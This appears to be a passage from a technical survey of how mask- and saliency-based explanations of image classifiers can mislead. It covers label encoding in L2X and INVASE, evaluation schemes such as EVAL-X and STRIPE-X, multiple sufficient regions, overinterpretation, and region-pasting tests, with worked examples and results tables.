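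### How a mask can contain the answer

Some methods train a new network, the predictor, together with the masker, so that the predictor gets used to pictures with hidden pixels. Two well-known examples are L2X and INVASE. If $s$ is the set of pixels that the masker selects, $x_s$ the picture with only those pixels visible, $y$ the true label and $q$ the predictor's probability, the joint objective is

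$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{masker}(x)} \big[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\, |s|\,\big]$$

INVASE penalises the number of selected pixels $|s|$ in this way, while L2X fixes it in advance.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a code can develop between the two networks. With handwritten digits it works like this:

1. The masker receives the whole picture and classifies it, say as a 7.
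2. It selects a single pixel at a position that stands for 7, perhaps in an empty corner.
3. The predictor receives a picture in which only that pixel is visible. The pixel may be black, as it would be for most other digits.
4. The predictor ignores the pixel's value and outputs 7 because of its position.
5. The answer is correct and the mask is tiny, so training strengthens the code.

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel per digit, although that pixel doesn't show which strokes make a digit a 7. A network given the whole image reached 97.8%.

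This is encoding, and Jethani and colleagues proved that the joint objective favours it. If the picture fully determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as labels, and every extra pixel adds to the penalty, then an optimal masker never selects more than one pixel. A picture with $D$ pixels has $D$ possible masks with one visible pixel, so each of $K \le D$ labels can have its own mask, and showing more pixels would only increase the penalty.

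When the label is uncertain, the mask has to encode a list of probabilities, and there are plenty of masks for that too. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has 307,721 possible masks with at most two visible pixels.

The lemma describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. INVASE, for example, tended to select much the same pixels for every digit. Encoding also requires a predictor that can learn the code, so a masker trained against a fixed classifier can't develop one in this way. In Żołna's procedure both networks change, but the masker's loss falls when the classifier is unsure, so a code that revealed the label would raise that loss. The 2026 method of Formby, Wang and Smith trains a classifier together with its masker, so encoding is possible in principle.

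A less obvious failure is that the masker can leave out an input that only determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal troponin value, a heart scan may best predict whether the patient will die. If the value is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A masker can select the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second without ever selecting troponin, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image is visible. They proved that whenever the possible cases use different sets of inputs, leaving out the deciding input scores better on the joint objective.

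This was tested on artificial data with eleven inputs. One input affected the label only by determining which of the others did. Although this input mattered in every case, INVASE selected it in 38 to 47% of cases and L2X in 24 to 62%.

### Testing with random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator $q_\eta$ that never trains on the masker's selections:

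$$\max_\eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)} \big[\log q_\eta(y \mid x_r)\big]$$

A coin toss decides whether each pixel belongs to $r$, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from their values. The evaluator is then tested on the masker's selections. A network retrained on those selections would learn to read the label from the pixel positions, so it would not reveal that the masker had encoded the label there.

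Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks in the same way, and trains the masker against this predictor.

| Method (handwritten digits) | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the evaluator did hardly better than guessing among ten digits. The size of the drop calls for some caution, because the evaluator had practically no training on pictures with one visible pixel. The coin tosses used to mask its training pictures leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost always between 340 and 440.

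In theory, it learns the right probabilities for every possible selection. Jethani and colleagues checked this on the eleven-input data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections, and the two approaches gave similar scores. Images have far too many possible selections for this check. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one black pixel can't identify a digit, but smaller differences between methods could partly reflect how many pixels each one selects.

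The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists compared the selections for 50 X-rays and almost always ranked REAL-X's first. They judged whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis, which is again a test of plausibility.

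REAL-X always selected the deciding input in the artificial data, but up to 10.7% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

### Leakage in a map for a chosen label

A map can give away the label even if no predictor has learned a code. Grad-CAM, LIME and many other methods produce a map for a label that the user supplies. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call it label leakage when such a map makes the supplied label look more likely than it is. In their example, a hospital note includes the words "denies chest pain", and the full note implies a 55% chance of readmission. If a map for "readmission" left out "denies", the remaining words might suggest an 80% chance.

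If the user supplies the true label, the selected parts of the input can predict it better on average than the complete input does. This is provably impossible for a map computed from the input alone. A map that uses the model's predicted label still depends only on the input, but it can exaggerate the prediction for individual inputs. In the toy classifier with three patches, for example, hiding patch C raises the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.98.

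They recommend methods that try to keep the whole list of probabilities close to the original one. In its simplest form, such a method looks for a small selection $s$ with a low value of

$$\sum_c f_c(x) \ln \frac{f_c(x)}{f_c(x_s)}$$

In the toy example this is 0.02 when patches A and B are shown and zero when all three are. Apart from the size penalty, it therefore favours showing C, while a preservation objective favours hiding C. The squared distance in SEAMS has a similar effect on whichever output the user chooses to preserve.

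### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let $E_s$ be 1 if the explanation selects exactly the set $s$, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_s,\, E_s = 1) \;\ne\; P(y \mid x_s)$$

In words, knowing that the explanation chose these inputs says more about the label than the values of the inputs do.

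Their smallest example has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation shows only $a$ in the first case and only $b$ in the second. Suppose it shows that $a = 1$. Based on the value of $a$ alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if $c = 1$) and 0.5 (if $c = 0$). But the explanation shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, so the probability is 0.9. The probabilities differ because the choice of input reveals $c$, even though the explanation never shows it.

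Puli and colleagues use this example to expose a gap in EVAL-X. They prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but an encoding explanation can still outrank one that doesn't encode. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_s; y \mid x_s)$$

where EVAL-X is the average log-probability of the label given the selected values, and $I$ measures how much the choice of inputs adds to them. In their experiments $\alpha$ is 20. The scores for the three-input example follow directly from these definitions, and higher is better:

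| Explanation | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| only whichever of $a$ and $b$ counts | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |

Puli and colleagues built pictures in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label "dog" or "cat", and allowed REAL-X to select one patch. In every picture, it selected the animal photograph that supplied the label rather than the coloured patch. Training with random masks, as REAL-X does, therefore doesn't rule out encoding when the mask has to be very small.

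STRIPE-X detects this but penalises it so heavily that, in the three-input example, an explanation that never shows anything would score −0.69, far above the one that correctly picks $a$ or $b$ each time. A good score means that the choice of inputs does not itself reveal the answer, but it does not mean the explanation is useful. Estimating the penalty requires training additional models, and Puli and colleagues caution that errors in these models can lead to wrong scores.

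### Selecting without looking at the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard: a selection must also reveal nothing about the hidden inputs. They prove that this holds exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected inputs. Ordinary saliency methods are unlikely to meet this standard because they compute the map from the whole picture, so changing a hidden patch can change which patches they mark.

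Their method, SUWR, meets the standard by revealing the input in stages. At each stage a network uses only what is already visible to decide whether to stop and, if not, which inputs to reveal next. It can't hide an input once it has revealed it. In the three-input example, it could reveal $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$, which gives the explanation in the first row of the table. If it may reveal only one input, it has to choose without any information and can't do better than the last row.

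Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR predicts as well as the best existing methods while selecting few inputs. The guarantee has a drawback for photographs, because the method must choose its first patches without knowing where anything is, and any empty patches it reveals while searching for a small bird stay in the final mask.

### The classifier or the data

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X, as described here, learn from the true labels, so their selections show which pixels predict the label in the data. An existing classifier may use quite different pixels. Puli and colleagues point out that the same methods can explain a model if they learn from its outputs instead of the true labels.

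That substitution still leaves a problem. In the polar bear example, the classifier detects only snow, and bears and snow always appear together in the dataset. An evaluator trained to predict the classifier's answers from random parts of these pictures will learn that a visible bear always goes with the answer "polar bear". For those pictures, a mask that shows only the bear then gets a perfect EVAL-X score without needing a code, even though the classifier ignores the bear.

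Whatever usually appears with the visible part of the image replaces the hidden evidence, as with FIDO's generator. Only pictures of bears without snow, or snow without bears, can therefore show which of the two the classifier uses.

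## Several different regions that support the same prediction

A mask can mark a region that the classifier does respond to and still mislead, because other regions of the picture could also support the same prediction. The I-GOS researchers first noticed this on pictures such as one of a school bus, which *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reproduces. The network could recognise the bus from a small part of the picture, but it stayed confident when they hid that part.

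The three-patch classifier behaves the same way. If a mask keeps only A, someone who takes A as the reason for the prediction will wrongly expect the classifier to fail without it, although B alone is enough.

The optimiser may leave out the region that is more important to know about. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found three small sufficient regions in a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "tennis racket". Two included part of the racket and gave the label a confidence of about 0.23. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to suspect that the shorts could also produce the label.

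### Searching for one region after another

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, describe a search that carries on after its first success. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label's probability at or above a threshold $\tau$ when average values replace all the others. The search has four steps:

1. Start from the whole picture and hide the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. Repeat until no pixel is left, and record the order.
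2. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels form the first subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the rest of the picture.
4. Stop when the remaining pixels together no longer reach $\tau$.

The first step continues until the picture is empty because the probability can fall below the threshold and recover later. Removing any single pixel from a finished subset brings the probability below $\tau$, and so does hiding all the subsets together. The search returns separate groups of pixels as separate subsets if each group is enough for the label, like the inputs of a logical OR, but returns one large subset if the classifier needs all the groups at once.

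Carter and colleagues call the collection complete, meaning that no subset of the remaining pixels reaches the threshold $\tau$. The toy classifier shows that this can fail. With $\tau = 0.7$ the search finds A and then B, but with $\tau = 0.8$ it stops after A, because B and C together reach only 0.73, although B alone would reach 0.88. Completeness is guaranteed only if showing more pixels never lowers the probability, and even then the search skips subsets that overlap with earlier ones.

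### How common this is

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for multiple sufficient regions in ImageNet's validation images. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal combinations that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. Since 49 patches have more than 500 trillion combinations, they used a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising combinations, extends each by one patch, and repeats. The search found a sufficient region of at most ten patches for about 80% of the images, while Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one for only about half.

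When Shitole and colleagues allowed regions to share one patch, their widest search, which kept 15 combinations, found a single region in 59% of pictures and two to five regions in 31%. With no sharing, 79% of pictures had a single region. The paper also reports averages of about five and two regions per picture, which are hard to reconcile with these percentages. A narrower search that kept 3 combinations raised the share of pictures with a single region from 59% to 65%, so the counts depend partly on how wide the search is.

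They also depend on what counts as sufficient. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's tool, MULTEX, has no fixed grid. It starts from a ranking of pixels by their estimated causal influence, which it takes from ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe in full. MULTEX then reveals one circular area at a time, enlarging and moving the circle until the classifier gives the original label, and trims away the pixels it doesn't need. These are the shares of 3,923 ImageNet pictures by the number of non-overlapping regions that it found for ResNet-50:

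| Requirement | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top label | 8% | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| Same top label and at least 90% of the original confidence | 52% | 31% | 12% | 4% |

Most images contain more than one region that is enough on its own for the classifier to predict the same label. About half still do when the region must also preserve most of the classifier's confidence.

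In 2025, Kelly and Chockler compared how many pixels a classifier needs when different methods rank the pixels. To keep the label, LIME's ranking required about 14% of the image and ReX's 4%. Grad-CAM's required 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on a transformer. When the pixels also had to reproduce the original confidence, LIME's and Grad-CAM's rankings required barely more of the image than ReX's. The regions differ less in size under this stricter requirement, but regions of equal size can still contain different pixels.

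### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Some sufficient regions look like scattered specks. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied such regions in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), using CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels. They ranked each picture's pixels by backward selection, as in step 1 above, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels) and replaced the rest with the average value. They then trained new networks on these sparse pictures and tested the networks on sparse versions of the test pictures.

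| Network | Accuracy on whole pictures | Same network on the chosen 5% | New networks trained on the chosen 5% | New networks trained on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on whole pictures. Four people who looked at 100 of the sparse pictures named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people on whole pictures. On ImageNet, new networks trained on a chosen 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original on whole pictures. The sufficient pixels for a pizza traced the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light lay in the sky.

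Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence in regions that look meaningless to people. They argue that the patterns in these regions are real statistical signals in the data, because the pixels keep their original values and new networks trained on them can classify unseen pictures. If so, a method that favours natural-looking masks may hide what the classifier uses.

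The random pixels are good evidence for one part of this argument, that a few scattered pixels carry information about the class. Nobody selected them for any label, yet new networks still reached about 50% accuracy from them, five times the rate of guessing.

The results for the selected pixels are harder to interpret, because the selection itself can encode the label. New ResNet20 networks reached 94.9% accuracy on pixels selected by a ResNet18, compared with 92.5% for ResNet20 on whole pictures. Removing 95% of a picture can't add information about its class, so the selection probably encoded some of what ResNet18 had computed from the whole picture. The other combinations fit this explanation, since accuracy was about 92.5% on pixels selected by ResNet20 and 94.9% on those selected by ResNet18, whichever type of network classified them.

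As a precaution, Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the label the network predicted, not the true one. This keeps the true label out of the selection when the network is wrong, but the selection can still encode the prediction. The comparison with random pixels can't detect such a code. Training new networks on the chosen positions alone, without the colours, would show how much the positions reveal.

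The chosen pixels also transferred poorly between networks trained on whole pictures. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the 5% of pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that each network relies on different signals. The search may also have exploited quirks of a single network, as Gupta and colleagues' mask did when it made a classifier label a picture of a bird as a frog. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so leaving the pixels unaltered restricts the search little. Running the same search for wrong labels would help to tell the two explanations apart.

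The search method also affects which pixels are chosen. Backward selection would take about 4 billion runs of the network for one ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used gradients on ImageNet and hid 100 pixels at a time. The chosen pixels clustered along the borders, which they took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10 the two searches chose different pixels, and the gradient search again favoured the edges. Some of the clustering on ImageNet may therefore come from the gradient search.

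Overinterpretation shows that not every odd-looking mask is an artefact, but it does not establish that a network relied on the specks when it was given the whole image. Carter and colleagues found that ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, need larger subsets than their members do, and they recommend ensembles partly for this reason. A pattern that produces a confident prediction in one member often fails to do so in the others.

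### Stricter kinds of sufficiency

One way to rule out accidental regions is to demand that the prediction survive more than one replacement. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three standards. Let $(x_S; z)$ be the picture that keeps region $S$ and takes everything else from $z$. The region $S$ is sufficient

- for one fixed replacement $z$, if the classifier gives $(x_S; z)$ the same label as $x$;
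- on average, if this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $z$ is random;
- for every replacement, if it holds for all $z$ within a stated range.

In the toy example, A alone is sufficient when each hidden patch adds 0. If each hidden patch instead adds $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, the total with only A visible is 0, 2 or 4, and the classifier answers "cat" in three cases out of four. A alone is therefore sufficient on average if $\delta$ is at least 0.25, but it fails the strictest standard because the total can be 0. Only A and B together keep the label for every value from $-1$ to $+1$, so here the strictest standard also leaves a single smallest region.

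Kelly and Chockler study a similar requirement, that a region preserve the label no matter which other parts of the picture are visible. They prove that such a region must share pixels with every destroying region. An ordinary sufficient region doesn't have to. For example, when patch C contributes $-3$, A is a sufficient region and B is a destroying region.

Establishing strict sufficiency takes a lot of computation. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient region is NP-complete even for one fixed replacement, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The problem is at least as hard for the other two standards. They therefore train the classifier to produce the region itself. Their network has one output for the label and another that scores each pixel, and it selects the pixels that score at least 0.5. In a second pass, it classifies the image with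 the remaining pixels replaced. Training rewards the network for correct labels, for giving the same label in both passes, and for selecting few pixels.

For the strictest standard, an adversarial attack searches for the most harmful change to the unselected pixels, changing each value by at most 0.12. The table gives the average region size and, in brackets, the share of regions that remained sufficient under attack.

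| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% (98.1%) | 0.9% (84.6%) | 0.2% (77.3%) |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 40.4% (97.6%) | 60.7% (92.4%) | 79.0% (90.9%) |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4% (99.3%) | 13.0% (90.4%) | 0.5% (80.9%) |

The trained network produces a region almost instantly, while the other two methods took more than four minutes per ImageNet picture. But accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet, though it rose slightly on digits. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more if it includes attacks. The regions also explain only the newly trained network.

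The attack test is less strict than it sounds because a limit of 0.12 keeps the unselected pixels close to their original values, leaving most of the picture visible. When only 0.5% of an ImageNet picture is protected, the result mainly measures how well the network resists attacks on the other 99.5%. Testing every replacement within a range is stricter than testing one fixed replacement only if the range includes that replacement. On the digits, the regions from existing methods passed the attack test at least 97% of the time, but only 16% to 46% of them kept the label when black replaced everything else.

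Bassan and colleagues trained a version with random replacements that kept 99.1% of its predictions on the digits with 0.65% of the pixels, or about five. Since the same network selects the pixels and classifies the image from them, it could in principle learn to encode its prediction in the choice of pixels, as L2X did with a single pixel.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Retraining a classifier can change its explanations even when its accuracy stays the same. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves an extreme version of this for gradient maps. The proof starts with a classifier that has two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and smooth apart from occasional kinks. It adds a constant to $g$ where the classifier outputs $+1$, making it positive, and subtracts the constant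 where the classifier outputs $-1$, making it negative. The sign of the new function matches every label, but its gradients are those of $g$ except close to the boundary between the labels.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 200 networks on each image dataset, varying only the random seed, and compared the networks' gradient maps of the same picture. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the networks were about 92% accurate, but the maps from two networks shared on average only 26% of their five most important pixels. These maps scored 0.25 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Maps of two different pictures from the same network scored 0.50, so the choice of network affected the map more than the choice of picture did.

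Networks agreed much more on pictures of colon tissue. Two networks shared 63% of the top five pixels, and their maps had a similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for different pictures in the same network. The instability therefore depends heavily on the task. Averaging the maps of several networks made them more consistent on both datasets.

Each map can still be faithful to its own network despite these differences. The networks may use different evidence, or, as the proof allows, their gradients may differ widely without affecting the labels. SEAMS masks, which don't rely on the gradient at a single point, also overlapped little between a transformer and a convolutional network. Whichever explanation is right, a map made for one network is weak evidence about another, even if both are equally accurate.

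### Showing more than one region

If a single mask leaves out other sufficient regions, an explanation could show them all. Shitole and colleagues partly do this with a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The levels below show each region with one patch removed, then two, and so on, along with the classifier's confidence for each version, until the confidence falls below 40%. A reader can see which regions are sufficient by themselves and which patches each one needs.

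They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, each of whom saw ten pictures. For each picture, the students chose which of two partly hidden versions the classifier would classify with higher confidence. This comes close to Fong and Vedaldi's definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of ten right on average, compared with 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5.

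Some of the graph's advantage came from its interactivity. Clicking on an answer highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it, and another group without this feature scored significantly lower. According to the research group's retrospective, an earlier design reached only 66% accuracy, and people took 70% longer even with the improved one.

A complete list would be far worse. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that a picture with $n$ parts can have up to

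$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

minimal sufficient regions. For 49 patches this is about 63 trillion. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half the picture is green (with 49 patches, at least 24). In an entirely green picture, every set of 24 patches is a minimal sufficient region.

Even a complete list of regions predicts the label of every masked version of a picture only if showing more of the picture never changes the label. Real classifiers break this condition, as when the ladybug picture's label changed to newt. Complete lists are therefore not always fully faithful, and they are also too long to use. Neither problem justifies showing only one region. Two or three regions with little overlap would have been enough to reveal the tennis player's shorts, and in MULTEX's results fewer than 2% of pictures had more than six non-overlapping regions.

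A short list of regions can still mislead. For the green picture, it would show two sets of 24 patches and suggest that their positions matter. The rule "at least 24 green patches" is shorter to write down than either region and predicts the answer for any picture, but it doesn't appear in any list of regions from this one picture.

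## Moving the highlighted region into other images

A mask may explain the classifier's output only for the image it was made from. Researchers can test whether the explanation generalises by cutting out the highlighted region, pasting it into other images, and checking whether the classifier's output changes as the explanation implies. This also produces images that the dataset lacks. In the polar bear example, pasting a piece of snow into a photograph of a dog on grass tests the effect of snow without the bear.

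Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the host pictures, $R$ the highlighted region and $K$ a control region of equal size, and let $x_i \oplus R$ be host $i$ with $R$ pasted in. The quantity of interest is

$$T_c(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f_c(x_i \oplus R) - f_c(x_i)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f_c(x_i \oplus K) - f_c(x_i)\big]$$

that is, the mean change in the target label's probability minus the mean change that the control causes. The formula is an expository summary, and none of the studies below reports exactly this number. Suppose that pasted snow raises the probability of "polar bear" from 0.02 to 0.60 on average, while pavement of the same shape raises it to 0.05. Then $T$ is $0.58 - 0.03 = 0.55$. If a bear without its snow raises the probability only to 0.04, $T$ is $-0.01$, and a mask that outlined the bear did not show what this classifier uses.

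Pasting a region into another picture also covers part of that picture, so the test needs a control. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) used one in *SentiNet*, a detector for stickers that make a classifier give the same label to almost any picture. They cut out the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, pasted it onto 100 other pictures, and counted how many then got the original picture's label. They also pasted random noise in the same shape and recorded the classifier's confidence. If the noise lowers the confidence, the region may change labels merely by hiding the object in the picture it is pasted onto.

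In a test on a face-recognition network, most salient regions from 400 ordinary pictures did not change the labels of the images they were pasted into. In the few exceptions, noise of the same shape also left the network with low confidence. Ordinary salient regions therefore seldom override the rest of a picture, and Chou and colleagues treat a region that often changes the labels of other images as a warning sign of an attack.

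### The seal and the boat

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used pasting to investigate a single mistake, in which ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a great white shark "killer whale". Their method finds the filters (small groups of weights that detect patterns) whose gradients are unusually large for this picture compared with others. It then marks the pixels that most affect those filters. The resulting map highlighted a seal and a boat. The pasting test works the same way for this gradient-based map as for an optimised mask.

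Hiding the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" without changing the label. Hiding the most strongly highlighted areas corrected the label, while hiding parts the map had left dark, such as a person, made the network more confident in the wrong label. Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and the boat into other pictures of great white sharks, all of which the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of 40 pictures, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network may associate killer whales with the combination of sea animals and man-made structures, and show that ImageNet's pictures of killer whales often contain structures that look like the boat.

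A rise in 39 of 40 pictures is too consistent to be chance. But the effect was small, and Levin and colleagues report no control. Covering part of a shark probably lowers the probability of "great white shark", and the lost probability has to go to other labels. "Killer whale" is an obvious candidate, so pasting in a rock might have had a similar effect.

The small effect is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. Adding 2 to a label's log-odds raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only from 0.005 to 0.036. The region could therefore add the same amount to the log-odds in every image and still raise the probability much more in an image the network was already close to misclassifying. Averaging changes in log-odds would make it easier to compare images with different starting probabilities.

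### Swapping markers between X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured log-odds and used a control. They trained networks on chest X-rays with positive and negative cases from different sources. Their gradient-based maps often highlighted the printed markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between sources.

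They took one positive and one negative X-ray and swapped the markers. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

$$p = \frac{r+1}{1000+1}$$

where $r$ is the number of random swaps with a larger effect than the markers. The reported values of about 0.001 and 0.005 mean that no random swap lowered the positive image's score as much, and that four raised the negative image's score more.

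For this pair of images, that is good evidence that the marker mattered more than an arbitrary patch. The result also supports the explanation better than the shark experiment does, because the effect was large and both swaps moved the output in the predicted direction. The control was imperfect because most random patches of an X-ray contain no sharp, bright lettering. Testing a marker in a third style would have shown whether the networks responded to the particular style or to any unfamiliar lettering.

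### Testing an interpretation with real objects

The same approach can test a person's interpretation of an optimised pattern. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) optimised small patches that made a ResNet-50 label pictures of bees as "fly". An image generator produced the patches, so they contained recognisable shapes, in this case coloured balls. This suggested that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly. But the patches might also have worked because of patterns that people don't notice, as an optimised mask can.

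To find out, Casper and colleagues pasted in a natural object with the same visible property, a traffic light. In one picture, the network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. Nobody had optimised the traffic light's pixels, so a hidden pattern is a much less likely explanation. However, they show only the six host pictures out of 50 in which the confidence rose most, and they had usually tried up to ten natural objects. They call their evaluation a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how often the interpretation holds.

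In a follow-up, *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for natural pictures and reported success rates. For each pair of labels, they optimised patches to change the classifier's output from one label to the other, looked for natural pictures that produced similar activations late in the network, and kept the ten that worked best. The success rate is the share of host pictures that get the target label with the patch, minus the share that get it without the patch. The table shows how many patches had a success rate of at least 50%.

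| Labels | Pasted picture | Patches with at least 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | natural picture found by the search | 6.9% of 50,000 |
| Similar | centre of a picture of the target class | 10.4% |
| Clothing to traffic objects | natural picture found by the search | 1 of 1,000 |

For similar labels, the researchers chose the five that the network most often confused with the original. The network already gave these labels some probability, so a small increase could be enough to change its prediction. Similar classes also share most of their visible features, so one added detail can make the difference. To turn a cardigan into a fire engine, by contrast, the patch has to outweigh nearly everything else in the picture. Even so, 54% of the patches for clothing succeeded on at least one host picture. Someone who looked only at successful examples would greatly overestimate how general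 these associations are.

The second row is the most useful for interpreting a failure. Even patches that showed the target class rarely worked on even half of the host images, although the researchers had selected them in the same way as the others. In the 2021 study, where patches covered a sixteenth of the host image, patches containing whole pictures of the target class raised its average probability only to 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for an even spread over 1,000 labels. A region can therefore contain evidence for a label and still fail to change the classifier's answer.

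A successful patch doesn't show which of its properties changed the network's label. Some results have an obvious reading, for example that cats make the network label envelopes "carton", which Casper and colleagues attribute to a bias in the dataset. But the patches that changed the label from "redbone" to "vizsla", both breeds of brown dog, variously contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. The natural next step would be to paste each one separately.

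### Exchanging regions between two classes

These experiments begin with a region and measure its effect. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, work in the opposite direction and search for the smallest exchange that changes the label. They take a picture $x$ that the network labels $c$ and a second picture $x'$, the distractor, that it labels $c'$. The layers up to the last convolutional one turn each picture into a grid of cells, $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, and the method replaces some cells of the first grid with cells from the second:

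$$h^* = (1-a) \odot h(x) + a \odot P\,h(x')$$

Here $a$ is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for the others, and $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells so that any cell can move to any position. The remaining layers then compute a label from $h^*$. For bird photographs, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, which allows 49 × 49 = 2,401 single replacements. The method tries them all, keeps the one that raises the log-probability of $c'$ most, and repeats until the label changes.

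| Pictures | Cells in the grid | Average replacements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters | 16 | 1.46 |
| Birds, random other species | 49 | 7.4 |
| Birds, similar species | 49 | 5.3 |

As in the pasting experiments, related classes needed less change. The label will nearly always change if the method replaces enough cells, so a successful exchange means little unless it is small or stable. Goyal and colleagues checked stability by using different distractor pictures of the same species. The most important cell in the original bird picture was the same in 78% of cases, compared with 42% when they changed the distractor's species. The location therefore depended more on which species they compared than on which photograph they used. This is encouraging, but the test compared explanations of the same bird picture, so it doesn't show that a beak from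 one cormorant would have the same effect in pictures of many other birds.

The exchanged regions lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time, but they showed the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) builds on this work by looking for swaps between regions that match in meaning, and it uses several distractor images.

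Exchanging cells inside the network avoids the visible seams of a pasted patch, but a cell in a late layer can contain information from a much larger area than the box that marks it in the image. Goyal and colleagues made composite images only to illustrate the exchanges, so their results don't show that moving the pixels inside the boxes would change the label.

### Judging a feature by the pictures that contain it

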